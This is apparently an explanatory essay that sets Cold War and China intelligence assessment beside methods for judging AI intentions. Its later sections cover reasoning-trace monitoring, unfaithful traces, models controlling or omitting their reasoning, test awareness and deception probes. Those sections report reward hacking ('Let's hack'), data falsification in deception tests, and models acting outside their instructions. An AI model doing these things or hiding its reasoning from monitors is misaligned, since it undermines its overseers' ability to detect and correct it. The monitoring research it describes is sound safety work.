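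An example with invented numbers shows how an act can separate the two types. A state can disband tank divisions on its border, and its rival will relax if the cut convinces it. A benign state loses 1 point of security for each division it disbands. A hostile state loses 3 points, because it also gives up a means of conquest. A relaxed rival is worth 10 points to the benign state and 12 to the hostile one, which can exploit it.

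A cut of three divisions leaves the benign state 7 points better off and the hostile state 3 points better off. Both would make this cut, so the rival learns nothing from it. A cut of six divisions would still leave the benign state 4 points better off but the hostile state 6 points worse off, so only the benign state would make it, even though the hostile state has more to gain from a successful deception.

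The benign state may still be afraid to make the cut, because its rival could be hostile and attack once the six divisions are gone. If the state would lose 30 points in an attack and also miss out on the 10 it had hoped to gain, the cut is worth making only when the chance of attack is below 10%. A benign state that put the chance at 20% would keep its divisions, as would a hostile state. A smaller cut would be safer, but a hostile state would be more willing to copy it.

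So both sides can be benign and still fail to reassure each other. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), some optimists argue that benign states should always be able to find a signal that is costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk sending. Yoder and Haynes also note that there is little empirical work on whether states find such signals.

The argument works best when a state has some other protection. A country with a secure nuclear arsenal can give up many of its tanks without inviting an invasion, because any invader would still risk nuclear retaliation. Those tanks remain valuable to a government that hopes to conquer its neighbours. Deep cuts in conventional forces can therefore be a much smaller sacrifice for a benign nuclear state than for a hostile one. The Soviet Union had a secure nuclear arsenal when Gorbachev began to disarm.

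### The Soviet cuts of 1987 and 1988

The missile treaty of 1987 required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,000 more missiles than the United States did. Many of the Soviet missiles carried three warheads each, so the difference in warheads was even larger. The treaty also let American inspectors onto Soviet bases, which earlier Soviet governments had refused to allow.

But a hostile Soviet government might have accepted these terms, since the treaty also removed American missiles in West Germany that could have reached Soviet territory within minutes. Both superpowers kept thousands of longer-range warheads, and according to Yarhi-Milo, American intelligence judged that the treaty did not reduce the Soviet ability to wage a nuclear war. The treaty was better evidence of Soviet intentions than a speech, but probably not vastly better.

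Gorbachev's announcement at the United Nations on 7 December 1988 was harder to explain away. He promised to cut half a million men, roughly a tenth of the Soviet armed forces, within two years. The army would give up 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 combat aircraft in the European part of the Soviet Union and on its allies' territory. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband. He also promised to withdraw assault-landing troops and the units that help an army cross rivers under fire.

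NATO had spent decades preparing for a sudden armoured attack across Germany, and Gorbachev's cuts covered the forces that such an attack would need. He asked for nothing in return. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, would still have more tanks than NATO after the cuts, so an attack would still be possible.

The best alternative explanation is that the Soviet Union was short of money. A hostile government in financial trouble might also disband divisions, planning to rebuild them later. This weakens the signal but doesn't eliminate it, because a government that only wanted to save money could have started with poorly equipped units far from Europe and had little reason to start with tanks and bridging equipment on the front line.

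Western governments began changing their minds about Gorbachev before the December speech, though at different times. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told American journalists in November 1988 that they were no longer in a Cold War. The West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, had compared Gorbachev's talent for public relations to that of the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels in October 1986, but in June 1989 he welcomed Gorbachev to Bonn and signed a joint declaration with him.

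Yarhi-Milo finds that Ronald Reagan still saw Soviet intentions as expansionist until mid-1987. Gorbachev's acceptance of the American proposal on missiles did much to make him and his secretary of state, George Shultz, start to reconsider. Two events in 1988 then changed their minds. The Soviet Union began withdrawing from Afghanistan, which Shultz took as the end of the principle that Moscow never let go of a country it controlled. Gorbachev also proposed competitive elections, term limits and an independent judiciary at a Communist Party conference.

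This is roughly what Kydd's theory predicts. Gorbachev's proposals of 1985 and 1986 required little sacrifice and changed few minds in Washington, but his much larger sacrifices of 1987 and 1988 changed several. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary until late 1987, saw the same acts and did not change his mind. He wrote in 1990 that neither the treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its long-term aggressive designs.

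Others doubted whether Gorbachev would last. In April 1989 Dick Cheney, the new defense secretary, predicted that Gorbachev would probably fail and that someone more hostile to the West would replace him. No signal from Gorbachev could have fully settled that worry. But some of his acts limited what a successor could do, since a new leader could not have quickly reassembled the destroyed missiles or sent six tank divisions back into Central Europe.

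### Glaser, Kydd, and Haas and Owen against Rosato

A year after Rosato's article on inscrutable intentions, *International Security* published responses from Glaser, Kydd and colleagues. They had spent much of their careers working on theories of how states learn about each other. Their responses did not all rely on the same evidence.

Charles Glaser looks mainly to arms policy for evidence of a state's intentions. In work going back to the 1990s, he argues that a military build-up can convince a rival that the state is greedier than previously thought. Restraint can convince the rival that the state is less greedy, particularly when the state accepts verified limits on weapons suited to attack. Glaser also argues that even a state unsure of its rival's intentions can be safer agreeing to limit its weapons, because an arms race has dangers of its own.

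Rosato gives Glaser his usual reply about arms, that meaningful cuts are rare and offensive weapons are hard to tell from defensive ones. But governments can sometimes agree on which weapons to limit without settling which ones are offensive. In 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed a treaty that limited five types of equipment in Europe, including tanks, artillery and attack helicopters, because these were the most useful for a surprise offensive. Rosato's reply also largely fails to address Glaser's argument about the dangers of an arms race.

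Kydd mainly asks whether benign states can find acts that hostile ones would not copy. In 1997 he argued that states seeking only security can generally show that this is their aim, and so have little reason to fight each other. He later treated the end of the Cold War as a successful case of reassurance. Rosato objects that the United States kept building weapons, though it had ordered many of them earlier, when fears were greater. He also argues that deep concessions are rare because they are dangerous even for benign states.

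Kydd's model already accounts for the danger. It implies that frightened states will often send no signal, which helps to explain why Rosato finds so few good signals in the historical record. A rare signal can still be informative, but an assessor who needs a judgement this year may have to make it without one.

Mark Haas and John Owen look at a state's domestic politics. Owen argued in earlier research that liberal democracies trust states they regard as fellow liberals. Haas argues that leaders feel more threatened the further a rival's ideology is from their own. In a 2007 article, which Yarhi-Milo quotes, Haas found that most American leaders did not believe in Gorbachev's liberalism until he proposed major democratic institutions, despite earlier gains in tolerance and respect for human rights.

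Domestic reform has an advantage as a signal because a government can hold elections without becoming much weaker against a foreign rival, since what it gains or loses depends mostly on its own citizens. Soviet leaders still risked losing power at home by holding elections. A government that was only pretending to be friendly would have found it easier to sign treaties and keep its one-party state.

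Rosato answers with his points about nationalism and the freedom of democratic leaders. These are reasonable objections to the claim that democracies are always peaceful, but they are less effective against the claim that when a state suddenly changes its institutions, and gives up something significant to do so, this is evidence that its plans have changed. Haas's findings are limited for a different reason: they show what persuaded American leaders, and leaders can be persuaded by the wrong things.

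### What leaders and intelligence agencies noticed

A costly signal has no effect if its recipients are paying attention to something else. Yarhi-Milo uses archival evidence to test her theory of selective attention against two other accounts of what assessors look at. According to the behaviour thesis, assessors respond to costly acts other than changes in armaments, such as withdrawing from a foreign war or joining a binding institution. According to the capabilities thesis, they watch the size of the rival's forces.

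The behaviour thesis gains support if officials change their view of a rival when it signs an arms treaty and cite the signature as their reason, while the capabilities thesis gains support if they change it only after the rival has destroyed its weapons. Selective attention predicts that leaders will react differently from agencies. For each case, Yarhi-Milo checked when assessments changed and what reasons officials gave at the time.

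Her earliest Cold War case begins in 1977 with President Jimmy Carter. When Soviet and Cuban forces intervened in Ethiopia in 1978, his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought the intervention was part of a larger design, while his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought Moscow was taking an opportunity. Brzezinski sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. The table did not mention Soviet military capabilities, although the Soviet military build-up would have supported his argument.

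Carter wavered between them until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. He said the invasion had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else since he took office. Yarhi-Milo attributes this partly to a sense of personal betrayal, because Carter believed he had established an honest relationship with the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, at a summit in Vienna six months earlier. Vance still thought the Soviet motive was mainly defensive.

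Meanwhile, the intelligence agencies all based their judgments of Soviet intentions on measures of Soviet strength. They also disagreed, with the CIA seeing opportunism and the military agencies seeing expansionism. Agencies that thought Moscow was confident in its power expected it to become more aggressive. The agencies made almost no use of the interventions that preoccupied the White House.

The gap was just as wide under Reagan. His agencies attributed Gorbachev's early initiatives to Soviet economic decline and a wish to slow American defence programmes. They thought Gorbachev's long-term aim was to preserve and advance Soviet influence and relative military power. They also overestimated Soviet strategic forces and defence spending, which Yarhi-Milo thinks contributed to their exaggerated view of Soviet hostility. The December 1988 announcement did not change their assessment of the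 military balance. They revised it only in late 1989, when the Soviet army had begun to carry out the cuts.

Reagan, by contrast, repeatedly cited his four summits with Gorbachev and wrote that their chemistry was close to friendship. He also gave Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union and was impressed when some of them received exit permits. But granting the permits required almost no sacrifice from the Soviet state, so a hostile government that knew how much Reagan cared about them could have granted them just as easily.

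The third case is Britain's reading of Nazi Germany. It should have suited the capabilities thesis, because Germany started out far weaker than Britain and rearmed at unprecedented speed. Yarhi-Milo found that selective attention fitted best even with this case included. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, is the best-known example of a leader who trusted a personal impression. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, he wrote to his sister that he thought Hitler could be relied on to keep his word, but German troops occupied Prague six months later.

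Chamberlain and Reagan used much the same kind of evidence, but only Reagan's judgement has held up well. A leader who intends to break a promise has every reason to be convincing in person, so a good impression should change an assessor's view only a little. Yet leaders seem to find such impressions the hardest evidence to discount.

Better evidence will therefore not always produce better judgements. Weinberger had plenty of evidence about Soviet conduct, but he based his judgement on Gorbachev's commitment to communism, and he still said in 2002 that Gorbachev was a committed communist. Almost nothing the Soviet Union did abroad could have changed an assessment made on that basis. An assessor can guard against this by writing down beforehand which acts would change the assessment. Reagan did something similar when he publicly asked for a withdrawal from Afghanistan. The list should include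 only acts that would hurt a hostile state, because a rival that learns what is on the list can immediately carry out any acts that would do it no harm.

### Counting Beijing's words

Scholars of China have revived the argument about cheap talk. In *What Does China Want?*, published in the summer of 2025, Kang, Wong and Chan used computer-assisted text analysis to study 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping. Their main sources were the Communist Party newspaper *People's Daily*, the party magazine *Qiushi*, and speeches by Xi and other senior officials. They focused on three expressions: "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States".

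They conclude that China is a status quo power, more concerned with the stability of its regime than with expansion. It cares about its borders, its sovereignty and its foreign trade. They argue that almost all its main concerns go back at least to the nineteenth century and have not grown with its power. They therefore think a hostile American military posture in the Pacific is unnecessary and may create the tension it is supposed to manage.

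Kang and colleagues concede that they can't know whether China's stated goals are empty rhetoric. But they argue that Beijing repeats these goals to its own population, even to children in primary school, so the goals are at least what it wants its people to believe. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* (2025), a newsletter post defending the article, goes further and argues that a story told to 1.4 billion people constrains the government, which would suffer politically if it visibly contradicted that story.

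If that were right, Chinese domestic propaganda would be what Fearon calls a costly signal, a commitment made at home that the government would suffer for breaking. But a government that controls the press may not suffer much. After years of denouncing fascism, Soviet newspapers stopped attacking Nazi Germany almost as soon as Stalin signed his pact with Hitler in 1939. Beijing might not even need to change its story, since it regards Taiwan as part of China and could describe an invasion as an internal matter.

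The same post criticizes Western analysts for believing China's threats while dismissing its assurances, and asks what principle could justify this. Fearon's theory suggests discounting the threats too, because a government that would rather not fight over Taiwan may still sound ready to, to deter the island from declaring independence. One reader commented that few aspiring hegemons announce their ambitions, and that China's official language would probably look much the same whether it had such ambitions or not, which makes the language weak evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

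In the summer of 2026, *International Security* printed four letters in response from Doshi and colleagues. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones of the University of Kent objects that the data show only what China says it wants. He adds that the point about schoolchildren does not resolve this, because a government may not believe what it wants its people to believe.

Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall argue that counting mentions of "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to attack it, according to a summary of the letters from Doshi and colleagues. Chinese officials often complain about "certain countries" or "hegemonism" and leave the audience to work out who they mean. When Xi accused "Western countries led by the United States" of containing China in March 2023, foreign journalists treated it as news because he rarely named the country. A program that counted only the name would miss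 most of the hostility in years of speeches. This problem is easier to fix than the one Gruffydd-Jones raises because researchers can add euphemisms to the search, though they will need people who know the language well to find them.

The letters also object that the article seriously overlooks China's open clashes with its neighbours, which bear on how much risk Beijing will now accept. In March 2024, for example, a Chinese coast guard water cannon injured several crew members on a Philippine supply boat in the South China Sea. The letters dispute that other Asian countries remain relaxed about China's claims, and warn that a war over any of those claims would shatter the regional status quo. Even if China's aims are limited, they could lead to a very large war if they include Taiwan.

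Kang, Wong and Chan published a reply alongside the letters. The part of their original case that is easiest to defend is the claim that China's goals have long been stable. Such stability would be hard to fake over several generations, and their critics can largely accept the claim. But it doesn't establish what Beijing plans to do about those goals, or when.

Stacie Goddard, in *The Authors Respond* (2020), also rejects the idea that what states say carries little weight, but for a different reason. Drawing on cases involving the United States, Prussia, Germany and Japan, she argues that established powers judge a rising power by how it justifies its aims. They are more willing to accept its reasons when they believe the international order they favour is under attack. Her theory is about what persuades governments, which may not be what should persuade them. In 1938 Hitler justified his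 claim to the German-speaking parts of Czechoslovakia by appealing to self-determination, a principle British leaders supported, and this helped him get them.

### Where the two camps agree

Neither camp thinks a state can be certain of another great power's intentions. Both expect a hostile government to lie when it loses nothing by lying, and both accept that a state's plans can change after a rival has read them correctly. Optimists admit that the most convincing signals are sometimes too dangerous to send, and Rosato concedes that past behaviour is sometimes a guide.

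Optimists and pessimists disagree mainly about how often good evidence is available and how much safety a state should risk on it. For both, almost all of that evidence is what a government has said or done where others could see it. Kydd built his theory for assessors who cannot watch the rival's leaders reach their decisions.

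## Reading the reasoning an AI system writes down

An AI developer can usually read the reasoning trace that its model wrote while reaching a decision. How useful the trace is as evidence of the model's intentions depends largely on whether the model needed to write it. A trace the model needed is part of its deliberation, but if the model could have reached the same decision without writing anything, the trace may leave out the consideration that mattered most.

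### Why hard tasks need written reasoning

Nearly all leading language models use a design called the transformer, which computes each new token by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers. Later layers can use what earlier layers have computed, but results cannot travel back down the stack. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain that the model can feed a late result into the early layers only by writing it as text and reading it back. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the stack can hold therefore has to pass through the written reasoning. A person multiplying two four-digit numbers similarly needs paper for the partial products.

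A model could in principle use words in a private code, but Korbak and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, think that current models do not do this by default. The models learned language from human writing and tend to use words as people do. People can therefore usually follow the text when a task is hard enough to require written reasoning. But the text may leave out something relevant, because a model might write out the harmless steps and complete the damning ones inside its layers without writing them down.

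On easier tasks, models often write out their reasoning from habit, even though they don't need to. An assessor has less reason to rely on this habit, since training could remove it without making the model worse at these tasks.

Traces are also worth reading because developers typically reward the final answer and leave the trace ungraded. Only the answer has to look honest and helpful to score well, so the trace can contain things that the answer would omit. During training, models have written "Let's hack" when exploiting a flaw in the scoring. A model that didn't intend to cheat would hardly ever write that and then do it, so such a trace is strong evidence of the model's plan for that task, though much weaker evidence of any larger goal.

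Developers use monitors, usually other language models, to check a model's work for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model the company released in September 2026, describes tests in which a monitor answered questions about what a model had done. Monitors that could read the trace did substantially better than those that saw only the actions. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*, OpenAI has also said that monitoring traces helped its researchers reduce misaligned behaviour in its models.

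### Cabinet minutes and public declarations

A reasoning trace resembles the minutes of a rival's cabinet, which would be valuable to a spy. On a hard task it is more useful than minutes, because the model cannot continue without its text, while ministers would reach the same decision if nobody took minutes. The trace is then more like the letters between ministers who can confer only in writing, where anyone who intercepted all the letters would have the deliberation itself.

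Minutes can mislead because both the people who speak at a meeting and the people who write it up have an audience in mind. In November 1937 Hitler told his war and foreign ministers and the heads of the army, navy and air force that Germany would have to take living space by force. His military adjutant, Colonel Friedrich Hossbach, wrote up the meeting five days later. Many historians have read the record as evidence of a plan for war, but A. J. P. Taylor argued that Hitler was mainly manoeuvring to win support at home for rearmament.

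A trace becomes more like a public declaration when training rewards it for how it reads. Suppose a developer penalises any trace that mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and both earn the same score. After enough of this training, a benign model and a hostile one would both write clean traces.

This is one of four reasons Korbak and colleagues give for calling the opportunity to read traces fragile. The pressure can also be indirect. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training answers to please people may make traces more pleasing too. Human raters may also see a model's traces and prefer the ones that sound agreeable. Customers might spot problems if developers showed them traces, but Korbak and colleagues do not recommend this because a company would then be tempted to train its traces to look safe.

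Their other two reasons concern traces that become unreadable or disappear. Heavy reinforcement learning rewards whatever text leads to the right answer, so the text may drift away from ordinary English, as minutes might drift into a private shorthand. New network designs could let a model reason at length internally without writing anything down. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model score traces for legibility and coverage, which are roughly whether a reader can follow the text and whether it contains the reasoning behind the answer.

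Even if a model hasn't been trained to make its reasoning trace look good, a clean trace reassures an assessor only to the extent that a hostile model's trace would have looked worse. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is hostile. If a task needs long written reasoning, and a hostile model's plan would appear in its trace nine times in ten, a clean trace lowers that chance to about 2.4%, as the search by very well-placed spies did in the earlier example. If the task is easy and the plan would appear only one time in five, a clean trace lowers the chance only to about 17%.

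It therefore matters whether dangerous acts are hard. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the worst ones are, especially those that require planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they leave the question open. Once a model controls a company's payments, approving a bad payment may take it very little thought.

A trace can also make its reader less suspicious. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. One OpenAI model checked records of violations by another, and missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also had the full traces. In its account of the test, OpenAI does not explain the difference or give the number of records. In other experiments Exame mentions, traces helped monitors catch problems they would have missed. Still,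 an assessor who reads a plausible justification for an act may stop investigating the act.

### Do traces mention what changed the answer?

Researchers call a trace faithful if its steps match the computation that produced the answer. They cannot observe that computation directly, so many of them add something to the prompt that could change the answer and check whether the trace mentions it. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks that option is right. If the model switches to the hinted option, the hint probably caused the switch.

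In April 2025 Anthropic researchers ran a test of this kind on two reasoning models. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did so in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer without mentioning the hint.

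If hostile plans appeared in traces as often as Claude mentioned its hints, a clean trace would reduce the chance of hostility only from 20% to 16%. On difficult tasks, a clean trace is probably stronger evidence than this comparison suggests. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, so the experiment measures how often a model writes down an influence that it has no need to write down. It provides little evidence about reasoning that a model could not do without the text.

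Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that omitting a hint does not by itself make a trace unfaithful, because a trace of a few sentences has to leave out most of an enormous calculation. They repeated the hint test on three small open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and at least 80% of the traces in which a model followed a hint did not mention it. They then examined those traces in other ways.

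One check was to replace the whole trace with three dots. If the model then gave a different answer, the trace had contributed to the original one. The answer changed for more than 20% of the silent traces in many settings, and for 60% in one.

In another experiment, Zaman and Srivastava separated two routes by which a hint could affect the answer. To test the direct route, they added the hint to the question but kept the trace the model had written without it. To test the indirect route, they left the hint out of the question and substituted a trace that the model had written after seeing the hint but that did not mention it. If this substitution made the hinted answer more probable, the hint must have acted through the written steps. With the professor's hint, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three models on all three sets of questions.

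So a trace can be part of the reasoning and still omit what started it. Suppose a minister has taken a bribe and argues in cabinet that the briber's bid is the cheapest. The argument persuades the other ministers, and the minutes record it accurately. A historian could use those minutes to explain the cabinet's vote, but an assessor trying to learn the minister's motive would still not know about the bribe. Zaman and Srivastava's results therefore support using the trace as a partial explanation of an answer more than as a record of motives.

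They also find that reading more traces can help. When one of the models answered the same question 16 times under the professor's influence, it had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once. If mentions were independent, a model that mentioned the professor in only 13% of its traces would do about as well. Extra attempts made little difference for the small models when the hint was in the question's formatting or hidden labels. An assessor investigating a single act usually has only the trace that came with it, although the developer can run the model again in a copy of the situation.

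The evidence has other limits. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to decide whether traces mentioned the hints, and it found only 31% of the mentions that human readers found. They repeated two of their checks on traces that contained none of the hint's words, and the conclusions held. Tests of two larger models gave broadly similar results, though one model's traces made the hinted answer less likely when the hint was in a hidden label.

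Planted hints are artificial, but unfaithful traces also occur without them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions on ordinary test questions. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments cannot be the real reason for the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better than others, though not perfectly.

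*Thought Branches* (2025) suggests investigating such cases by restarting the model from different points in its trace to see which sentences push it towards an answer. Historians cannot rerun a cabinet meeting in this way to see which speeches influenced the decision.

### Altering the trace on request

An incomplete trace can still be useful if the model cannot control what it leaves out. A hostile model that could write any trace could mislead its readers, much as a government could by writing false minutes for a spy to steal. OpenAI has tried to measure how close models are to having this control over their traces, which it calls controllability.

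Its test combines questions from established exams and coding benchmarks with an instruction about the trace, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The score is the share of traces that comply. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported results for 13 models. No current frontier model scored above 15.4%, and the lowest score was 0.1%. Models often wrote in the trace that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it.

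The 13 models came from several companies. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists them, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1.

OpenAI took the low scores as good news, because a model that cannot keep its trace in lowercase probably cannot disguise its reasoning either. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. OpenAI also said that it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low, and it began reporting them for new models as an early warning.

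The warning came within six months. OpenAI reports in its September system card that GPT-6 Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, followed it in 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%.

The March figure of 15.4% and the September figure of 60.9% are not directly comparable. The March scores cover the full collection of tasks and traces of any length, while the September scores cover three sets of exam questions and a narrow range of lengths. Length matters because models have less control over longer traces. The three models in the September comparison were also not among the 13 in March. The sound comparison is among those three, which answered the same questions and wrote traces of similar length. The increase in their scores is very large, and OpenAI found it on all three sets of questions and for all eight types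 of instruction.

The system card's examples are stranger than its percentages. In one, the models were given a physics question and told to alternate capital and small letters. Astra wrote its whole solution that way. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing whether to follow the instruction, and did not follow it. In another example, Astra was told to answer a trivia question while thinking about anything else. It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct answer.

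An AI system can write a description of a desk as its reasoning and still answer a factual question correctly, because recalling a fact takes no written steps. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. If it cannot, Korbak and colleagues' argument still holds for tasks hard enough to require written reasoning, and the important question is how hard a task now has to be.

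Monitoring an AI system by reading its written reasoning must be harder than it was. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, reports that AISI found Astra could solve, without written reasoning, maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. Astra did about ten times better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra wrote shorter reasoning traces than Sol and more often left them empty or nearly empty. These short traces often omitted the evidence a monitor needed. Most of the gap between the two models closed when Astra wrote at length.

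On one set of health questions, the gap remained even in long traces. A patient's stated opinion changed Astra's answers, but the reasons in its traces looked independent of that opinion, much as in the hint experiments. Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Astra was therefore franker in its public answers than in its private traces, the reverse of what an assessor might expect.

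### Why newer models depend less on the text

Pachocki and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI investigated the causes in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026. They measured models' ability to control their traces and to do without them, either of which could make traces less useful. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent.

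Ordinary progress is part of the cause. Networks that predict text better after their first stage of training can also do more without writing out their reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this link from outside the company. Developers have good reason to improve prediction, since it is what makes models capable, so they would be making the trace less informative even if they never trained a model to hide anything.

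Some changes to the network's design also improve reasoning without text. OpenAI says it is quite confident that Astra's design did not cause the increase in controllability specifically. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* doubts OpenAI's denial that recurrent depth is behind the loss of monitorability. Recurrent depth gives the model more steps before it writes each token by passing numbers through some layers repeatedly. The doubt is reasonable because OpenAI found that controllability rose along with the ability to work without text, but this does not show that the design caused either increase.

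Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning trace. In March, OpenAI reported that one small model's control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning, but in the more recent case of Astra it rose. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise Astra's traces directly, so avoiding direct rewards and penalties does not seem to be enough to keep control low.

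Cost is another obstacle to long traces. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, cites earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long trace sometimes matched a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power, which is a serious expense for a company answering millions of requests.

Pachocki and colleagues call the two abilities in the November study imperfect proxies, and neither measures hostile intent. A model that writes in lowercase on request is following instructions, as its developer trained it to do. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers stress that the ability to alter a trace does not prove deliberate deception, and that models with more control were no better at escaping monitors in separate trials.

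Controllability still matters because, as it spreads, a hostile model becomes more likely to produce a clean trace. This makes a clean trace weaker evidence of good intentions, even when the model that wrote it is benign.

Based on AISI's tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

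The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards traces for being informative about the model's output. Bakker and Anwar tried it on three models whose traces would become less useful under other researchers' training methods, such as training for brevity, and monitorability improved in all three. The reward does not depend on a monitor's verdict, so it gives the model no direct reason to please a monitor. But a trace can help a reader predict what a model will write next and still omit the reason, as the minister's speech did. It is also unclear whether the method would work on a system as capable as Astra, or on one with something to hide.

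### When a model writes that it may be in a test

Reasoning traces sometimes include remarks that the situation looks like a test. These remarks are useful to assessors because good behaviour in a recognised test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. How often they appear varies greatly with the setting.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of 3 November by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They used a safety test, Respecting Warnings, which checks whether a model stops when it meets a barrier such as a message denying access. They compared six models in this test with the same models in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

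| Setting | Model | Share of runs with written suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting Warnings test (Infobae) | Six OpenAI models | 57.0–83.7% |
| Similar situations in real Codex use (Infobae) | The same six | 4.6–23.5% |
| Apollo Research's deception tests (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1%, or 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort |
| Simulated coding work inside OpenAI (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
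| The same simulation (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The real work behind the simulation (OpenAI) | Several models | 0.76% |

The two figures for real use differ partly because Hsu and Arnesen looked at situations similar to their test, while the simulation drew on a much broader set of coding tasks. Models also mistakenly write such remarks during real work. The remarks are guesses, and a wrong guess can be dangerous. AISI notes in the system card that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrote that real systems were simulated, then took actions outside their instructions.

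Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although one would expect a model that recognises a test to behave better in it. The model's guess about the test's purpose mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models respected warnings 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that they should, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, perhaps because they took the warning for one of those instructions.

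The test and real-use cases matched only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. But these models were apparently trying to do what the examiner wanted and often got it wrong, which complicates the idea of a patient, hostile model that behaves well whenever it notices an examiner. An assessor relying on such a test could overestimate the danger as easily as underestimate it.

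Apollo Research, an independent group that tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo said that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because Astra so often wrote that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

OpenAI tried to remove the problem from its simulation of coding work by excluding every task on which either model had written that it suspected a simulation. On the remaining tasks, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but OpenAI identified both the suspicion and the misbehaviour by reading traces. Astra's traces are shorter than Sol's and often less informative, so some of its misbehaviour may have gone unflagged because the traces didn't show it.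 Astra could also have recognised some of the remaining tasks as simulations without writing so. To detect recognition that a model doesn't write down, researchers have to look for it in the model's activations, and some have tried steering the activations to suppress it.

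## Examining a model's internal activity

A developer can save every activation in its model. Each layer of a large model produces several thousand activations for every token, and it is difficult to know what they mean.

### Training and testing a probe

To build a probe for deception, researchers start with labeled examples, such as truthful answers from a model and lies it was instructed to tell. They run the model on these examples and record its activations at one layer. Then they look for a direction, which is a list of numbers, one for each activation, that separates the honest answers from the lies.

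Suppose a layer had only three activations, which averaged 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 in the honest cases and 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 in the lies. Subtracting the first list from the second gives the direction 0.6, 0, 0.3. To score a new case, the probe multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. The honest average scores 0.15 and the lying average 0.60, so the researchers might set the alarm halfway between them, at about 0.38. A new case with activations of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.51 and triggers the alarm. Real probes use thousands of activations and a more careful statistical fit but work in much the same way.

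The researchers then test the probe on examples that weren't used to train it. They measure the detection rate, which is the share of lies that trigger the alarm, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest answers that trigger it. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

A probe can pass this test for the wrong reason. If all the lies came from role-play, it may have learned to recognise role-play rather than lying, so researchers should also try it on a very different kind of lie. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes a neuron in an older language model that seemed to encode one simple concept until researchers tried a different collection of texts. Henry, who builds probes, says his detect concepts, not intent. A model summarising a spy novel, for example, has to represent deception even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone.

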